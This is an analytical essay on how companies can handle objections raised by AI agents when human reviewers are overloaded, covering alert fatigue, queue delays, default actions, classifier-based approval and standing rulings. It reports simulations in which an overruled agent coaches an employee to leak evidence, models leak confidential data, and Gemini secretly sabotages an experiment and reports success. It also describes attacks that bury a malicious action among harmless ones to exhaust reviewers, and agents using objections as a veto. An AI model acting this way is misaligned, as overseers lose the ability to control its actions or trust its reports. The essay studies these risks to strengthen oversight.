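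Drug alerts are a closer comparison. When a doctor prescribes two drugs that may interact badly, hospital software interrupts with a warning, and the doctor can change the prescription or override the alert. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of these alerts, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. Overriding an alert lets clinicians carry on with their work, so if they click from habit, they are dismissing the warning by habit.

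Clinicians don't always override alerts out of habit, however. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that an alert may be a duplicate or concern an exception the clinician already knows about. In the studies O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of overrides judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. Differing definitions of "inappropriate" probably explain some of that range. Only five of the studies examined patient outcomes.

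Clinicians don't always dismiss alerts. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports that they accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts (63%) about painkillers for patients with certain gene variants. They accepted 40% when the patient had taken this type of painkiller before and about 96% otherwise, calculated from the published counts. They may have reasoned that a patient who had already taken such a drug safely could take it again. That reasoning may sometimes be wrong, but the difference suggests they weren't responding automatically.

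False alarms can still wear people down. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how they can lead clinicians to override alerts out of habit and overlook the ones that matter. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than 10. A busier shift could cause both more alerts and less vigilance, so the study doesn't show that the alerts caused the difference.

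### Why rare sound objections are easy to dismiss

People also miss a target more often when it is rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites a visual search experiment in which misses rose from 7% to 30% when the target appeared in 1% of images instead of 50%. Radiologists and airport security officers show the same effect.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out why people miss rare targets more often. When targets were rare, participants remained about as good at telling them from other items, but demanded much more evidence before reporting one. The shift was 1.8 standard deviations, though smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true figure may be lower. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis,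 Hout and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes most misses to drifting attention, based on an experiment with 60 people. Both explanations could be true, and both could apply to a manager reading mostly mistaken objections, although judging an argument is very different from searching an image.

Demanding more evidence can be reasonable. Suppose a manager would judge 84% of sound objections and 84% of mistaken ones correctly if she were equally strict with both. In the standard model of such decisions, the strength of the evidence follows two overlapping bell curves, one for sound objections and one for mistaken ones, and she accepts every objection above some cut-off. With the archive's losses of $100,000 for overruling a sound objection and $10,000 for accepting a mistaken one, the best cut-off depends on how many objections are sound:

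| Share of objections that are sound | Sound objections she should accept | Mistaken objections she should accept |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 96% | 39% |
| 1% | 44% | 2% |

If only 1% of objections are sound, even a fully alert manager who wants to minimise losses should dismiss more than half of the sound ones. Telling her to try harder would not fix this, but filtering out weak objections before she reads them would, because she could then reasonably be less strict with the rest. Good triage therefore raises *q* both by getting sound objections to her and by making her more willing to accept them.

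### A model of tired reviewers

*Oversight Has a Capacity* describes fatigue with a simple formula. A reviewer who has already handled *ℓ* cases judges the next one reliably with probability

*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*))

where *C* is her capacity. If *C* is 25, she is perfectly reliable for 25 cases, 60% reliable after 45, and only 20% reliable after 65 or more.

In the simulation, an AI guard scores 125 actions for risk, lets those below a threshold run and passes the others to the reviewer. With a high threshold, the guard itself lets dangerous actions through. With a low one, it sends the reviewer so many harmless actions that she is worn out when the dangerous ones arrive. The safest threshold is somewhere in between:

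| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if she reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The author chose the shape of the simulated fatigue curve instead of measuring real reviewers, and the result that reviewing everything is less safe follows from that choice. The percentages are also poor targets for a company, because about two-thirds of the 125 actions were dangerous by the author's labels. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect, whereas the testers in Anthropic's experiment missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. Fatigue may therefore be a smaller part of the real problem than it is in the model.

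The paper also simulates an attacker who hides one malicious action among many harmless ones. With a guard that escalates 88% of routine actions, the attack succeeds 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. With a guard that escalates 26%, it starts to succeed only after about 100. A company's own agents can cause the same problem without an attacker, by raising so many trivial objections that reviewers miss a sound one.

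The paper credits earlier work for the idea of a reviewer who tires as the system sends her more cases. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) developed FALCON, a method that decides whether an AI or a human expert should classify each image in a series. They mention a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when about 50 is typical. In their model, an expert's accuracy first rises as she warms up and then falls along an S-shaped curve. Accuracy in one example starts at 80%, peaks at 95% and declines towards 50%. FALCON counts the cases she has handled and learns which new cases are still worth sending her.

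On four collections of images, FALCON was more accurate than methods that assumed the expert never tires. Those experts were simulated too, so neither paper measures how quickly real people tire. Zhang and colleagues also assume that only the cases sent to the expert tire her and that she doesn't recover until the next session. A records manager might open her first objection after three hours of meetings, so counting the objections she has read would underestimate how tired she is. It is still plausible that accounting for fatigue would help. A company could show her only higher-stakes objections late in her day, or hold the difficult ones until morning if the disputed action can wait.

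### Sending fewer cases to people

The companies that build agents mostly respond to approval fatigue by asking people less often. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity call it a core vulnerability, and that Microsoft argues for escalating only higher-impact or uncertain actions. This matches the threshold rule for when an agent should ask.

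Auto mode goes further by replacing most approvals with a classifier. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. Anthropic called it "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. In later field data, Anthropic looked at sessions its safety system had flagged and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. At that time users chose auto mode for themselves, so they may have used it for less risky work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

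In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post on the announcement, Simon Willison (2026) agrees that "confirmation fatigue is real" and that auto mode is better than constant approval. But he notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. Although all 720 attacks failed in a test Anthropic commissioned, he also wants more independent confirmation that auto mode resists malicious instructions hidden in material an agent reads. He imagines an attack in which the instructions for running a program's tests tell the agent to fetch files with a tool that secretly steals data. He would rather find ways to run agents without access to anything that could do serious harm.

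A classifier like this can't simply take over reading objections. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from it so that the agent can't persuade it to approve a bad command. The classifier did worse when Anthropic included the agent's messages and the results of its commands. But an objection is useful because of its explanation, so any automated reader would have to see the explanation and could accept a mistaken one because it was persuasive. It would be safer to have the automated reader check facts, such as whether the lawsuit exists and is still open. Auto mode can also help indirectly, since a manager who no longer approves hundreds of routine commands has more attention for objections.

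### Helping the reviewer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", because long use of AI wears down the attention and skills people need to supervise it. For example, a records manager who leaves all the filing to agents may forget what a legal hold looks like. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which tired people approve whatever is easy to skim, developers count those approvals as success, and training produces agents whose work is even easier to approve without thinking. They want developers to design agents around the needs of the people overseeing them.

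Mitchell and colleagues collect remedies from other fields but don't test them on agents. One is to have reviewers record their own view before they see the AI's recommendation. In the archive case, the company could first tell the manager that forty files mention a lawsuit, let her decide what to do, and only then show her the agent's advice. Her answer would depend more on the facts and less on the agent's confidence. Some critics expect people to adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns results for people to judge, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan that is already running. They acknowledge early evidence that people may dislike tools that make them rely less on AI.

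Better prompts take longer to read. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers took a median of 33 seconds per decision with the combined consequence and 16 seconds with the short description. They also refused slightly more harmless requests with the combined consequence. A third prompt, which presented the same facts in a chronological log, is a fairer comparison. Reviewers took 39 seconds with the log and refused 67.5% of harmful requests, compared with 75.8% with the combined consequence. The difference in refusals could be due to chance, but a company that already shows reviewers a full log risks little by adding a sentence on what the action would do.

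Planted test cases can improve detection and measure it. Airport security software already adds fake weapons to X-ray images of real bags. In one experiment in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), people looked for rare letters among similar shapes. When the researchers mixed 50 planted targets into 150 ordinary trials, detection of the real targets rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant increase in false alarms. In another experiment, planting one letter did not improve detection of another letter that the researchers never planted. So planted objections about legal holds might not help a manager recognise a privacy problem. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection compared with having two people check each image.

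Planted objections also use up reading time. If a quarter of the 40 objections a manager can settle in a day were fake, she would read only 30 real ones. Even if her recognition rate for sound objections rose from 68% to 75.6%, she would recognise about 17% fewer of them. An overloaded company should therefore plant only a few, to check whether she is still reading. Some should be mistaken, because otherwise a manager who accepts everything would get a perfect score. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and managers may start to work for the score.

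A company can also require the manager to give a reason when she dismisses an objection. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the most common reasons for dismissing drug alerts, such as "Will monitor", reveal little about fatigue. A manager could pick a phrase like that as automatically as she clicks "Proceed". A question such as "On what date did the hold end?" is harder to answer without looking. If each answer takes a minute, forty answers take the time needed for nearly seven objections, so it makes sense to ask only when the action is irreversible.

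Shorter shifts help if tiredness caused the decline in Anthropic's experiment. As a rough calculation, someone who catches 17% of dangerous commands over her first 50 prompts and 5% over the next 50 catches 11% overall. Two people who handle 50 prompts each would catch 17% without any extra reviewing hours, but a company that relies on rest alone would still miss 83% of dangerous commands.

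## What waiting for an answer costs

A rested manager who reads every objection closely can still answer too late to stop the deletion. How quickly she answers depends mostly on how much spare time she has.

### Why delay grows before the reviewer is fully booked

Suppose the manager can answer ten objections an hour. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from objection to answer, in hours, is

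1 ÷ (answers she can give per hour − objections that arrive per hour)

| Objections per hour | Share of her time in use | Average time to an answer | Average number unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 12 minutes | 1 |
| 8 | 80% | 30 minutes | 4 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 hours | 19 |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 hours | 99 |

Between the last two rows, objections rise by 4% and the delay becomes five times as long, because she can't use quiet time to answer objections that haven't arrived yet. If none arrive between 9:00 and 9:30 and seven arrive in the next half hour, two of them have to wait. When she has plenty of spare time, she soon catches up. At 9.9 objections an hour, she shortens the backlog by only one every ten hours, so a single busy morning can delay answers for weeks.

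The formula assumes that objections arrive independently and at random, that most answers are quick but a few take much longer, and that one person handles the objections in order without tiring or stopping. It also assumes that the queue has had time to settle, which takes months of continuous work at 9.9 objections an hour, so the ten-hour figure is more a warning of long delays than a forecast.

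Delays are often longer in real queues. If copies of one model object in groups of ten, the average delay rises from 30 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes when objections arrive at an average of eight an hour. If the same 64 objections a day instead arrive around the clock and the manager works eight hours, the average delay is over seven hours, even if arrivals and answer times are perfectly regular.

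Faster answers don't always shorten the wait. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a team that uses AI to draft its work and then reviews the drafts. Working this way can reduce the average time people spend on a task but increase the average wait, because a few errors come back and take a long time to fix. Suppose a summary tool lets the manager answer 95% of objections in three minutes, but the other 5% now take 50 minutes because the summary misled her. Her average time per objection falls from 6 minutes to 5.35, but the average wait before she starts on one rises from 24 minutes to 31.

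A backlog can also make itself worse. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) simulates a software team whose agents escalate questions in proportion to the work they complete, and unanswered questions carry over to the next work cycle. The agents escalate more often as defects and shortcuts pile up in the code, so a team that falls behind on quality also gets more questions.

Objections get answered sooner when managers share a queue. If two managers with separate queues each receive eight objections an hour, each objection takes 30 minutes on average. If they draw from one queue, the average falls to 17 minutes, because neither manager sits idle while the other has a backlog.

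### When an agent should search, keep working or ask

An agent can keep some messages out of the queue by looking for the answer itself. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies this choice for several agents that share one person. Those agents ask for missing information, such as the longest delivery time a buyer will accept, rather than raise objections. But an agent that has found a possible legal hold has similar options, since it can check the court records, clear other files or write to the manager.

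In the model, each agent has one task that requires one missing fact, and it may also have work that doesn't. In each short period, an agent can search once, do one unit of other work or wait. It can also send a question, keep searching while the question is pending, and withdraw it if the search succeeds. In each period, the person is available with a fixed probability and, if available, answers one question. A central controller makes all the choices and tries to minimise the total cost of delay, searches, interruptions and answers.

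Each failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the fact at all. If there is a 60% chance that they do, and a search then finds it half the time, the first search has a 30% chance of success and the sixth has about 2%. While its question waits, an agent with no other work should search again if

chance that the search succeeds × (cost of an answer + expected cost of waiting for the person) > cost of a search

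Suppose an answer and a period of delay each cost 1, a search costs 0.1, and the person is available half the time. The agent should give up after five failed searches. It should first ask the person at once if interrupting them costs 1.5 or less, but only after three failed searches if interrupting them costs 8.

One might expect an agent with other work to ask later, since it has something useful to do. Wang and colleagues prove that the opposite can happen. In their example, an interruption also costs 1, and a single search settles whether the records contain the fact, with a 50% chance that they do. Working through the model gives these expected total costs:

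| Other work left | Search first | Ask at once |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One unit | 3.60 | 3.55 |

An idle agent loses nothing by searching before it asks. A busy agent should ask at once and keep working while it waits, because searching would take it away from its other work. Asking at once raises the probability that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%. A company that judged its agents by how rarely they ask would therefore discourage some questions that are worth asking.

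The busy agent gains only 0.05 by asking at once, however, and that calculation ignores other agents waiting for the same person. Once they share her, the best order for answering questions also becomes harder to find. Suppose three agents each need a fact:

- Agent A's delay costs 4 per period, and its records have a 75% chance of containing the fact.
- Agent B's delay costs 1, and the chance is 10%.
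- Agent C's delay costs 0.5, and only the person knows the answer.

If only A and B are waiting, the person should answer A, the more urgent one. If C is waiting too, she should answer B first, because A will probably find its fact without her, leaving her free to answer C next. Wang and colleagues use this example to prove that no score based on each task alone, such as the earlier ranking of objections by expected saving per minute, always picks the right question. Choosing the wrong question in the example raises the total cost by less than 1% with two agents and about 4% with three, so a simple ranking may still be good enough.

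Their method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other by sharing the person, and counts that delay against the decision that causes it. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its average cost was within 0.07% of the best possible, and 18% lower than that of always asking, with the most urgent question first. The cost of always asking was 6% above the optimum when the person was always available, and 60% above when she was available a quarter of the time. Taking other agents into account lowered the average cost by 2% with four tasks and by 12% with 48.

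They also tested the method on purchasing tasks, using agents that ran on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and a script playing the person. When the person was rarely available and searches were expensive, the agents asked three questions instead of four for each set of four tasks, and costs were 11% lower on average than when each agent ignored the others. The test had only ten sets of tasks, and the savings varied widely.

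The model assumes that every answer and every successful search is correct. But an agent might find an old court notice, wrongly conclude that the hold has ended and withdraw a sound objection. Withdrawing objections can still save a lot of reading, but a company should log withdrawn objections and audit some of them.

### How long an answer is worth waiting for

Waiting pays when

chance that an answer prevents an error × harm avoided > expected cost of the delay

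Compare two steps the archive agent could take with the forty files. It could move them to another folder, which someone could reverse for $20, or delete them, which could destroy $100,000 worth of evidence. Assume that each hour's delay costs $50:

| | Move the files | Delete the files |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an answer prevents an error | 24% | 24% |
| Harm avoided | $20 | $100,000 |
| Expected benefit of an answer | $4.80 | $24,000 |
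| Longest delay worth accepting | About 6 minutes | 20 days |

If an answer takes half an hour on average, the agent should move the files without waiting for one. It should wait before deleting them, even if an answer takes ten hours on average.

The $50 figure applies when only the forty files have to wait. If one objection stopped every agent in the company at a cost of $5,000 an hour, even the deletion would justify a delay of less than five hours, so it is best to pause as little work as possible. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a system that saves the disputed step, lets the agent do other tasks, and resumes the step once someone approves it. Before resuming a deletion after two days, the system should check whether the facts have changed, because a new lawsuit might cover files that were safe to delete when the manager approved.

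Delay can also become more expensive over time. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026), a model of AI systems that pass tasks to human experts, allows each extra task in the queue to cost at least as much as the one before. Deadlines make the cost jump. If privacy law fined the company $30,000 for not erasing the files by Friday, waiting past Friday would cost more than the $24,000 an answer is worth, so leaving the files alone would also be risky.

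*SARC* (2026), a design for controlling agents while they run, compares the expected wait with the action's "reversibility window", the time before the cost of undoing it starts to grow. If the wait is longer than the window, asking a person offers little protection. A company can shorten the wait by hiring reviewers or sending them fewer questions, but lengthening the window is sometimes much cheaper. For example, keeping deleted files in a locked backup for thirty days gives the manager that long to answer.

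Agents can also object earlier. Askell and colleagues want Claude to raise concerns before it starts a task, and compare abandoning a task midway to a surgeon stopping partway through an operation. Objecting early also leaves more time for an answer. If the average delay is two hours, an objection sent six hours before a deletion has a 95% chance of being answered in time, compared with 39% for one sent an hour before. An archive agent should therefore scan for legal holds before it deletes the first file.

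### What happens if nobody answers

The *default* is what happens to a disputed action while nobody has answered the objection. Four common defaults would treat the forty files differently:

| Default | The files if nobody answers | Whose view prevails |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Stay where they are | The agent's |
| Do only the reversible part | Go into a locked folder | Neither, as long as the files stay there |
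| Proceed after a time limit | Disappear when the limit expires | The principal's |
| Proceed and record the objection | Disappear at once | The principal's, with a warning on file |

At a load ratio of 4, the default applies to the 120 of the day's 160 objections that go unanswered. If 30% of those 120 are sound and all have the same stakes as the archive case, stopping blocks 84 good orders and costs $840,000, while proceeding carries out 36 bad ones and costs $3.6 million. At these stakes, stopping is cheaper as long as more than about 9% of the unanswered objections are sound. For actions that are easy to reverse, proceeding will usually be cheaper.

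If work stops whenever an agent objects, the agent can block it until a reviewer answers. A badly trained agent, or one that dislikes a project, could delay the work just by objecting often. *SARC* nevertheless calls for systems to deny an action when nobody answers in time, because allowing it would make human oversight meaningless whenever reviewers were busy. In its example, an agent proposes an order worth at least €50,000, and the system cancels the order unless a manager approves it within 600 seconds. Denial keeps people in control in this case because the agent proposed the purchase. But if a manager has ordered a deletion and the agent objects, denying the deletion gives the agent the outcome it sought without anyone reviewing its objection. A company that applied its rule for permission requests to objections could accidentally give its agents a veto.

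The 600-second limit may also be too short. With eight requests an hour and capacity for ten answers, only about 28% of requests would get an answer within ten minutes, if expired requests stayed in the queue. The system would cancel most large orders, however sensible. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) lets each organisation choose whether to cancel an action or keep it on hold when time runs out. Either choice would leave the forty files in place, but after a cancellation the manager would have to repeat her order.

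Doing only the reversible part is often the best compromise. The agent moves the files to a locked folder, which removes them from daily use but preserves the evidence. However, someone has to decide what counts as reversible. If the agent decides, it can gain influence by calling steps it dislikes irreversible. It could also underestimate the harm, since someone may read an email before the sender recalls it. A fixed list of reversible actions, written by people, would limit both problems.

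A time limit favours the principal, and more so as the queue grows. Suppose a disputed action proceeds if the objection isn't answered within an hour. About 14% of disputed actions then go ahead unanswered at eight objections an hour, and 61% do at 9.5 an hour. A manager who wants to avoid criticism can also let the limit expire. The limit should therefore count only her working hours, and the company should track how often it expires.

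A wait can also expire without settling the dispute. In *AutoSwarm* (2026), a system for organising groups of agents, the question then stays open and passes to the agent's superior, who can seek clarification, reassign the work or drop an outdated requirement. If the superior is a person with her own backlog, the question waits there instead. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) describes a system of scientific research agents that never approves high-risk steps or permission requests automatically. The system can check whether anyone is present to answer, so an unattended agent can stop spending money instead of waiting forever.

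Proceeding and recording the objection causes no delay, and it suits small or reversible actions. The record makes it harder for the principal to claim later that nobody warned her, though it doesn't protect the evidence. It can also show which kinds of objections turn out to be right. But recording an objection is no more useful than staying silent if nobody reads the log.

### What an overruled agent does next

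All four defaults depend on the agent accepting the outcome. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘This is AI out of control’* (July 2026) reported on a simulation in which an agent did not. The simulation comes from the research by Lynch and colleagues that also found models mislabelling refusals. Claude Opus 4.5 played "Atlas", an assistant to a fictional safety team at Anthropic, with access to staff messages and research files. Its instructions were to do the right thing even when that was hard. Another AI played all the people.

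Anthropic was preparing to announce that a new model could withstand a known way of getting past its safeguards, even with 150 examples of bad behaviour in the prompt. Atlas found older results in which the model had failed with 15. It raised this with the head of evaluations, refused to move the results into a private archive, and then went to the team lead and the chief executive, a fictional version of Dario Amodei. He replied that he had reviewed the evidence and decided to proceed. Atlas said it respected that the decision was his.

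The model then launched, the head of evaluations resigned, and the older results disappeared from the shared drive. Atlas tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message. It couldn't post in a channel shared with other AI companies either. Atlas then sent a junior researcher, Jenny, a link to the evidence, listed ways a person could get it outside the company, and told her that outsiders were praising the misleading result. It warned her about the risk to her job and said it wasn't asking her to be a whistleblower. When she asked for help with the wording, it drafted an innocent-looking question, which she posted in the shared channel.

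Lynch and colleagues ran the scenario 20 times with each of 13 models and counted how often a model itself sent confidential information outside without permission. This happened in 9 of 260 runs, three times with Opus 4.7 and once each with six other models. Opus 4.5 never did it, but zero in 20 runs is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 14%. Atlas's coaching of Jenny would not have counted, and the researchers had no reliable automatic way to measure coaching, so its frequency is unknown. The closest comparison is a run in which Opus 4.7 refused to give Jenny its observations because it had agreed to drop the matter.

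Anthropic had not answered the Bureau's request for comment by publication. The Bureau quotes the company's post about the research, which described "clear misaligned behaviour" that needed further study and mitigation. It adds that the post didn't identify the overruled executive as a version of Amodei, whose name appeared only in the transcripts. Lynch told the Bureau that the behaviour was AI out of control, even if its motives were ethical. Maury Shenk, who runs an AI alignment company, replied that people can design such scenarios to reach a particular outcome, and that Anthropic has an incentive to present AI as dangerous. The simulation is good evidence that a model can work around a final decision, but we can't infer much from it about how often that would happen in an ordinary workplace.

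The chief executive did answer Atlas, so the objection wasn't lost in a queue. A fuller reply explaining why the older results didn't matter might have persuaded Atlas to stop, but the researchers don't report testing this.

Another of their simulations is closer to how a busy manager might behave. Gemini 3.1 Pro objected twice to an experiment that would change what another model could report about itself. The project lead then restricted its right to post in the discussion channel and told it the decision was final. In 11 of 20 runs, Gemini secretly sabotaged the experiment. In the published example, it replaced a key file with zeros and reported success. Nine other models each openly blocked or changed the experiment without permission in 5 to 13 of their 20 runs. In 12 of its runs, Gemini mentioned that it might be in a test, so it may have treated the situation as unreal. Still, muting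 an agent that objects shortens the queue without ending the disagreement, and people may then learn less about what the agent does.

Askell and colleagues ask Claude, when it won't go along with an instruction, to choose the most cautious option, such as raising concerns or declining to continue. They point out that an AI may not know the legitimate reasons for something that looks suspicious, may be the target of deception, and may repeat one mistake across many conversations. A principal can safely overrule an agent that follows this rule, even if her answer is hasty. If the agent might not follow it, a company needs to limit what the agent can reach. In the simulation, the block on outside email stopped Atlas but not Jenny.

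### Running fewer agents

A company can also prevent the queue by producing fewer objections. In *The Orchestration Tax is You*, Osmani (2026) argues that programmers should run only as many agents as they can properly review, which he puts in the low single digits for most people. He takes the idea from backpressure in computing, where a fast producer slows down to match a slow consumer. He also advises reviewing several agents' work in one sitting, because returning to a half-forgotten task takes time. Reviewing in batches saves the reviewer effort but makes finished work wait longer, so it suits objections to actions that are already on hold.

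*The Final Bottleneck*, an essay on the flood of AI-written code, reports that the open-source project OpenClaw had more than 2,500 proposed changes waiting. Many proposals become too out of date to use if they wait long enough. Another open-source project, Pi, has tried a harsher limit and automatically closes proposals from people its maintainers don't already trust. That keeps the queue short, but it rejects newcomers' good ideas along with their bad ones.

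Limiting the number of agents loses little if a person must review everything they produce, since extra agents would only add to the backlog. Anthropic's agents already spend about 80% of interactive sessions waiting. The archive agents, however, need a person only when they object. To keep the manager 80% busy, the company could run 40 agents instead of 200. It would avoid 128 objections a day but give up nearly 6,300 decisions that no agent disputed.

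Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much each mistake costs. Each extra agent raises 0.8 objections a day, and 30% of them are sound. If nobody reads them, the actions go ahead, and at $1,000 per mistake the agent causes an average of $240 in losses a day. The company should keep it running if the rest of its work is worth more than that. At $100,000 per mistake, the daily loss would be $24,000, and few archive agents could earn that much.

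Narrowing what agents may do preserves more of their output. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes a control system that can reduce an agent's permissions while it works, as well as pause, escalate, modify, defer or undo its actions. When objections surge, the company could temporarily remove the agents' permission to delete files but let them keep sorting and labelling. If a tenth of the 160 objections concern irreversible actions, the manager has to answer only 16 before the agents act, lowering her load ratio to 0.4. Tallam has tested the software that makes these decisions, but not the whole system with live agents. Narrower permissions could also add to the manager's load if agents ask for an exception at every blocked step.

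Companies can also adjust how readily agents ask. Wang and colleagues mention that the restaurant-booking company OpenTable can change its customer-service agents' escalation thresholds when staff are short. That limits the queue, but people then see fewer doubtful cases just when they have the least time to notice what they are missing. *SARC* suggests giving agents the rules in advance so that they propose fewer forbidden actions, and claims that halving escalations helps an overloaded team more than extra staff would. That is plausible for a large team, where one more person adds little capacity. For a lone manager who receives 9.5 objections an hour, adding a colleague would cut the average delay to about 8 minutes, while halving the objections would cut it to about 11.

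Any limit tied to the number of objections also creates an incentive to suppress them. If a surge of objections shuts down a department's agents, the department's managers will want agents that object less, whether or not the objections are sound. A limit based on how many irreversible actions the agents attempt would be safer, because they can't reduce that number by staying quiet.

Competition makes it harder for a company to wait for answers. A rival that lets its agents proceed without them can run all 200 and offer faster or cheaper service. That advantage may not last if the rival pays for its own mistakes, for instance through court penalties for destroyed evidence. But if customers or the public bear the harm, the rival can keep the gains from speed, and a company that waits may lose business to it without making anyone safer.

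Rules that bind all competitors would remove much of that advantage. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems once those rules apply. It doesn't set a maximum wait, and *SARC* acknowledges that lawyers disagree about how to turn such duties into technical limits. A regulator could still ask companies to report how long objections wait, how many expire, and what happens to the disputed actions in the meantime. A company could then no longer count its deletions as supervised if the answers to objections always came after them.

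## Settling many objections with one decision

A manager who answers objections one at a time has to write much the same reply each time another agent raises a point she has already considered. She could instead issue a *standing ruling*, one human decision that settles every later objection of the same kind. Suppose 60 archive agents object to a deletion order because it covers purchase records for products still under a ten-year warranty. At six minutes each, answering them separately would take her six hours. If she spends an hour on a ruling that settles all 60, she averages one minute per objection, and agents that find similar records tomorrow won't need to ask. Once the ruling has settled ten objections, it has saved her as much time as it took to make.

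### From sixty objections to one ruling

The company first collects the objections that share a reason, using the same grouping and merging as for a summary. The shared reason has to be narrow. "Staff need these records for warranty claims" fits all 60 objections and little else, while "someone may still need these records" would also cover the 40 files that mention a lawsuit.

The manager then reads the strongest version of the objection. If she read only the first version sent, she might reject a weak argument and never see a better one. Each agent has seen only its own archive, so the strongest version usually must combine facts from several agents. One agent may know that 4,000 warranties are still in force, and another that the repair shop looks up the purchase date for every claim. A third may know that many customers keep their own receipts. That fact counts against the objection,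 but she should see it too, because a one-sided case would raise *q′* as well as *q*.

She records her decision with its grounds and limits, so that agents can tell whether an unusual case falls outside it:

| Part of the record | Warranty ruling |
|---|---|
| Decision | Keep the purchase date, price and proof of purchase until the warranty ends, and delete the rest |
| Grounds | Staff need these three details for repairs and refunds, and nobody uses the rest |
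| Limits | Covers sales records only, not contracts or complaints |
| Review | In six months, or sooner if the warranty terms change |

The company sends the ruling to every instance already at work and to any it starts later. Before objecting, each agent checks whether a ruling covers its case. If one does, the agent follows it and logs the file, so the company can find every affected record if the manager changes her mind. An agent whose case differs in an important way can ask her to reopen the ruling.

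The hour may also lead to a better decision. The manager has time to call the repair shop and read the warranty terms. People may also examine a general proposal more closely than a single action, since Claude Code users reject a far larger share of its plans than of its permission prompts.

### Which points are worth a ruling

In *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000), the economist Luis Garicano models how a firm should divide knowledge among its staff. Workers meet some kinds of problem often and others rarely. Teaching a worker to solve each kind has a cost, but a worker who can't solve a problem passes it to a manager, which takes up the manager's time. It is best for workers to learn to solve the most common problems and pass the rest to managers. Workers should solve more kinds of problem themselves if teaching gets cheaper, and learn less and ask more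 if each question takes less of the manager's time.

A company has to train each new clerk, but it can send a ruling to 200 agents for almost nothing. The agents can also write a question in seconds, but the manager still needs six minutes to answer it. A company with AI agents should therefore settle more kinds of problem below the manager's level than a company with human clerks would.

Suppose the 160 daily objections again contain 30 distinct points, four of them common:

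| Point | Objections a day | Reading time a ruling would save each day |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty claims | 60 | 6 hours |
| Sales trends | 30 | 3 hours |
| Month-end timing | 20 | 2 hours |
| Broken links | 10 | 1 hour |
| Each of 26 rarer points | About 1.5 | About 9 minutes |

The manager could rule on the four common points in one four-hour day. Those rulings would then settle 120 objections a day and lower her load ratio from 4 to 1, though she would still need some slack to keep waits short. Ruling on the other 26 points would take 26 hours. She would recover that time after six or seven working days, but only if the same points kept coming up. A question about a particular lawsuit may never arise again, so she should answer it individually.

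Garicano's basic model treats every solved problem as equally valuable. A company should also consider the stakes, and keep escalating even a common objection if one wrong answer could ruin the business. The workers in his model know when they can't solve a problem, whereas an AI agent may wrongly conclude that a ruling covers its case.

### How a ruling can go wrong

When a manager makes a mistake in a ruling, every instance repeats it. Suppose she would answer 80% of 60 objections correctly at six minutes each, and has a 95% chance of getting the ruling right after an hour's work. If her errors are independent, she makes about 12 mistakes on average answering case by case, and very rarely more than 20. With a ruling she averages only three, but one time in twenty she gets all 60 wrong. At $10,000 per mistake, the ruling reduces the average loss from $120,000 to $30,000 but raises the loss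 on a bad day from about $200,000 to $600,000.

A mistaken ruling can also last a long time. Agents that follow it stop objecting, so the manager gets no further sign that she was wrong. If she had answered the 60 objections separately, some of her answers would probably have contradicted others, and the contradictions might have led her to reconsider.

Copies of one model may also misread a ruling in the same way. If 200 clerks receive an ambiguous memo, they will probably read it in different ways, and someone will notice. But 200 copies could all take "until the warranty ends" to mean the standard warranty, and delete the records of customers who had paid for an extension. The company could try the ruling on 20 agents first, so that a misreading caught at that stage does about a tenth of the damage.

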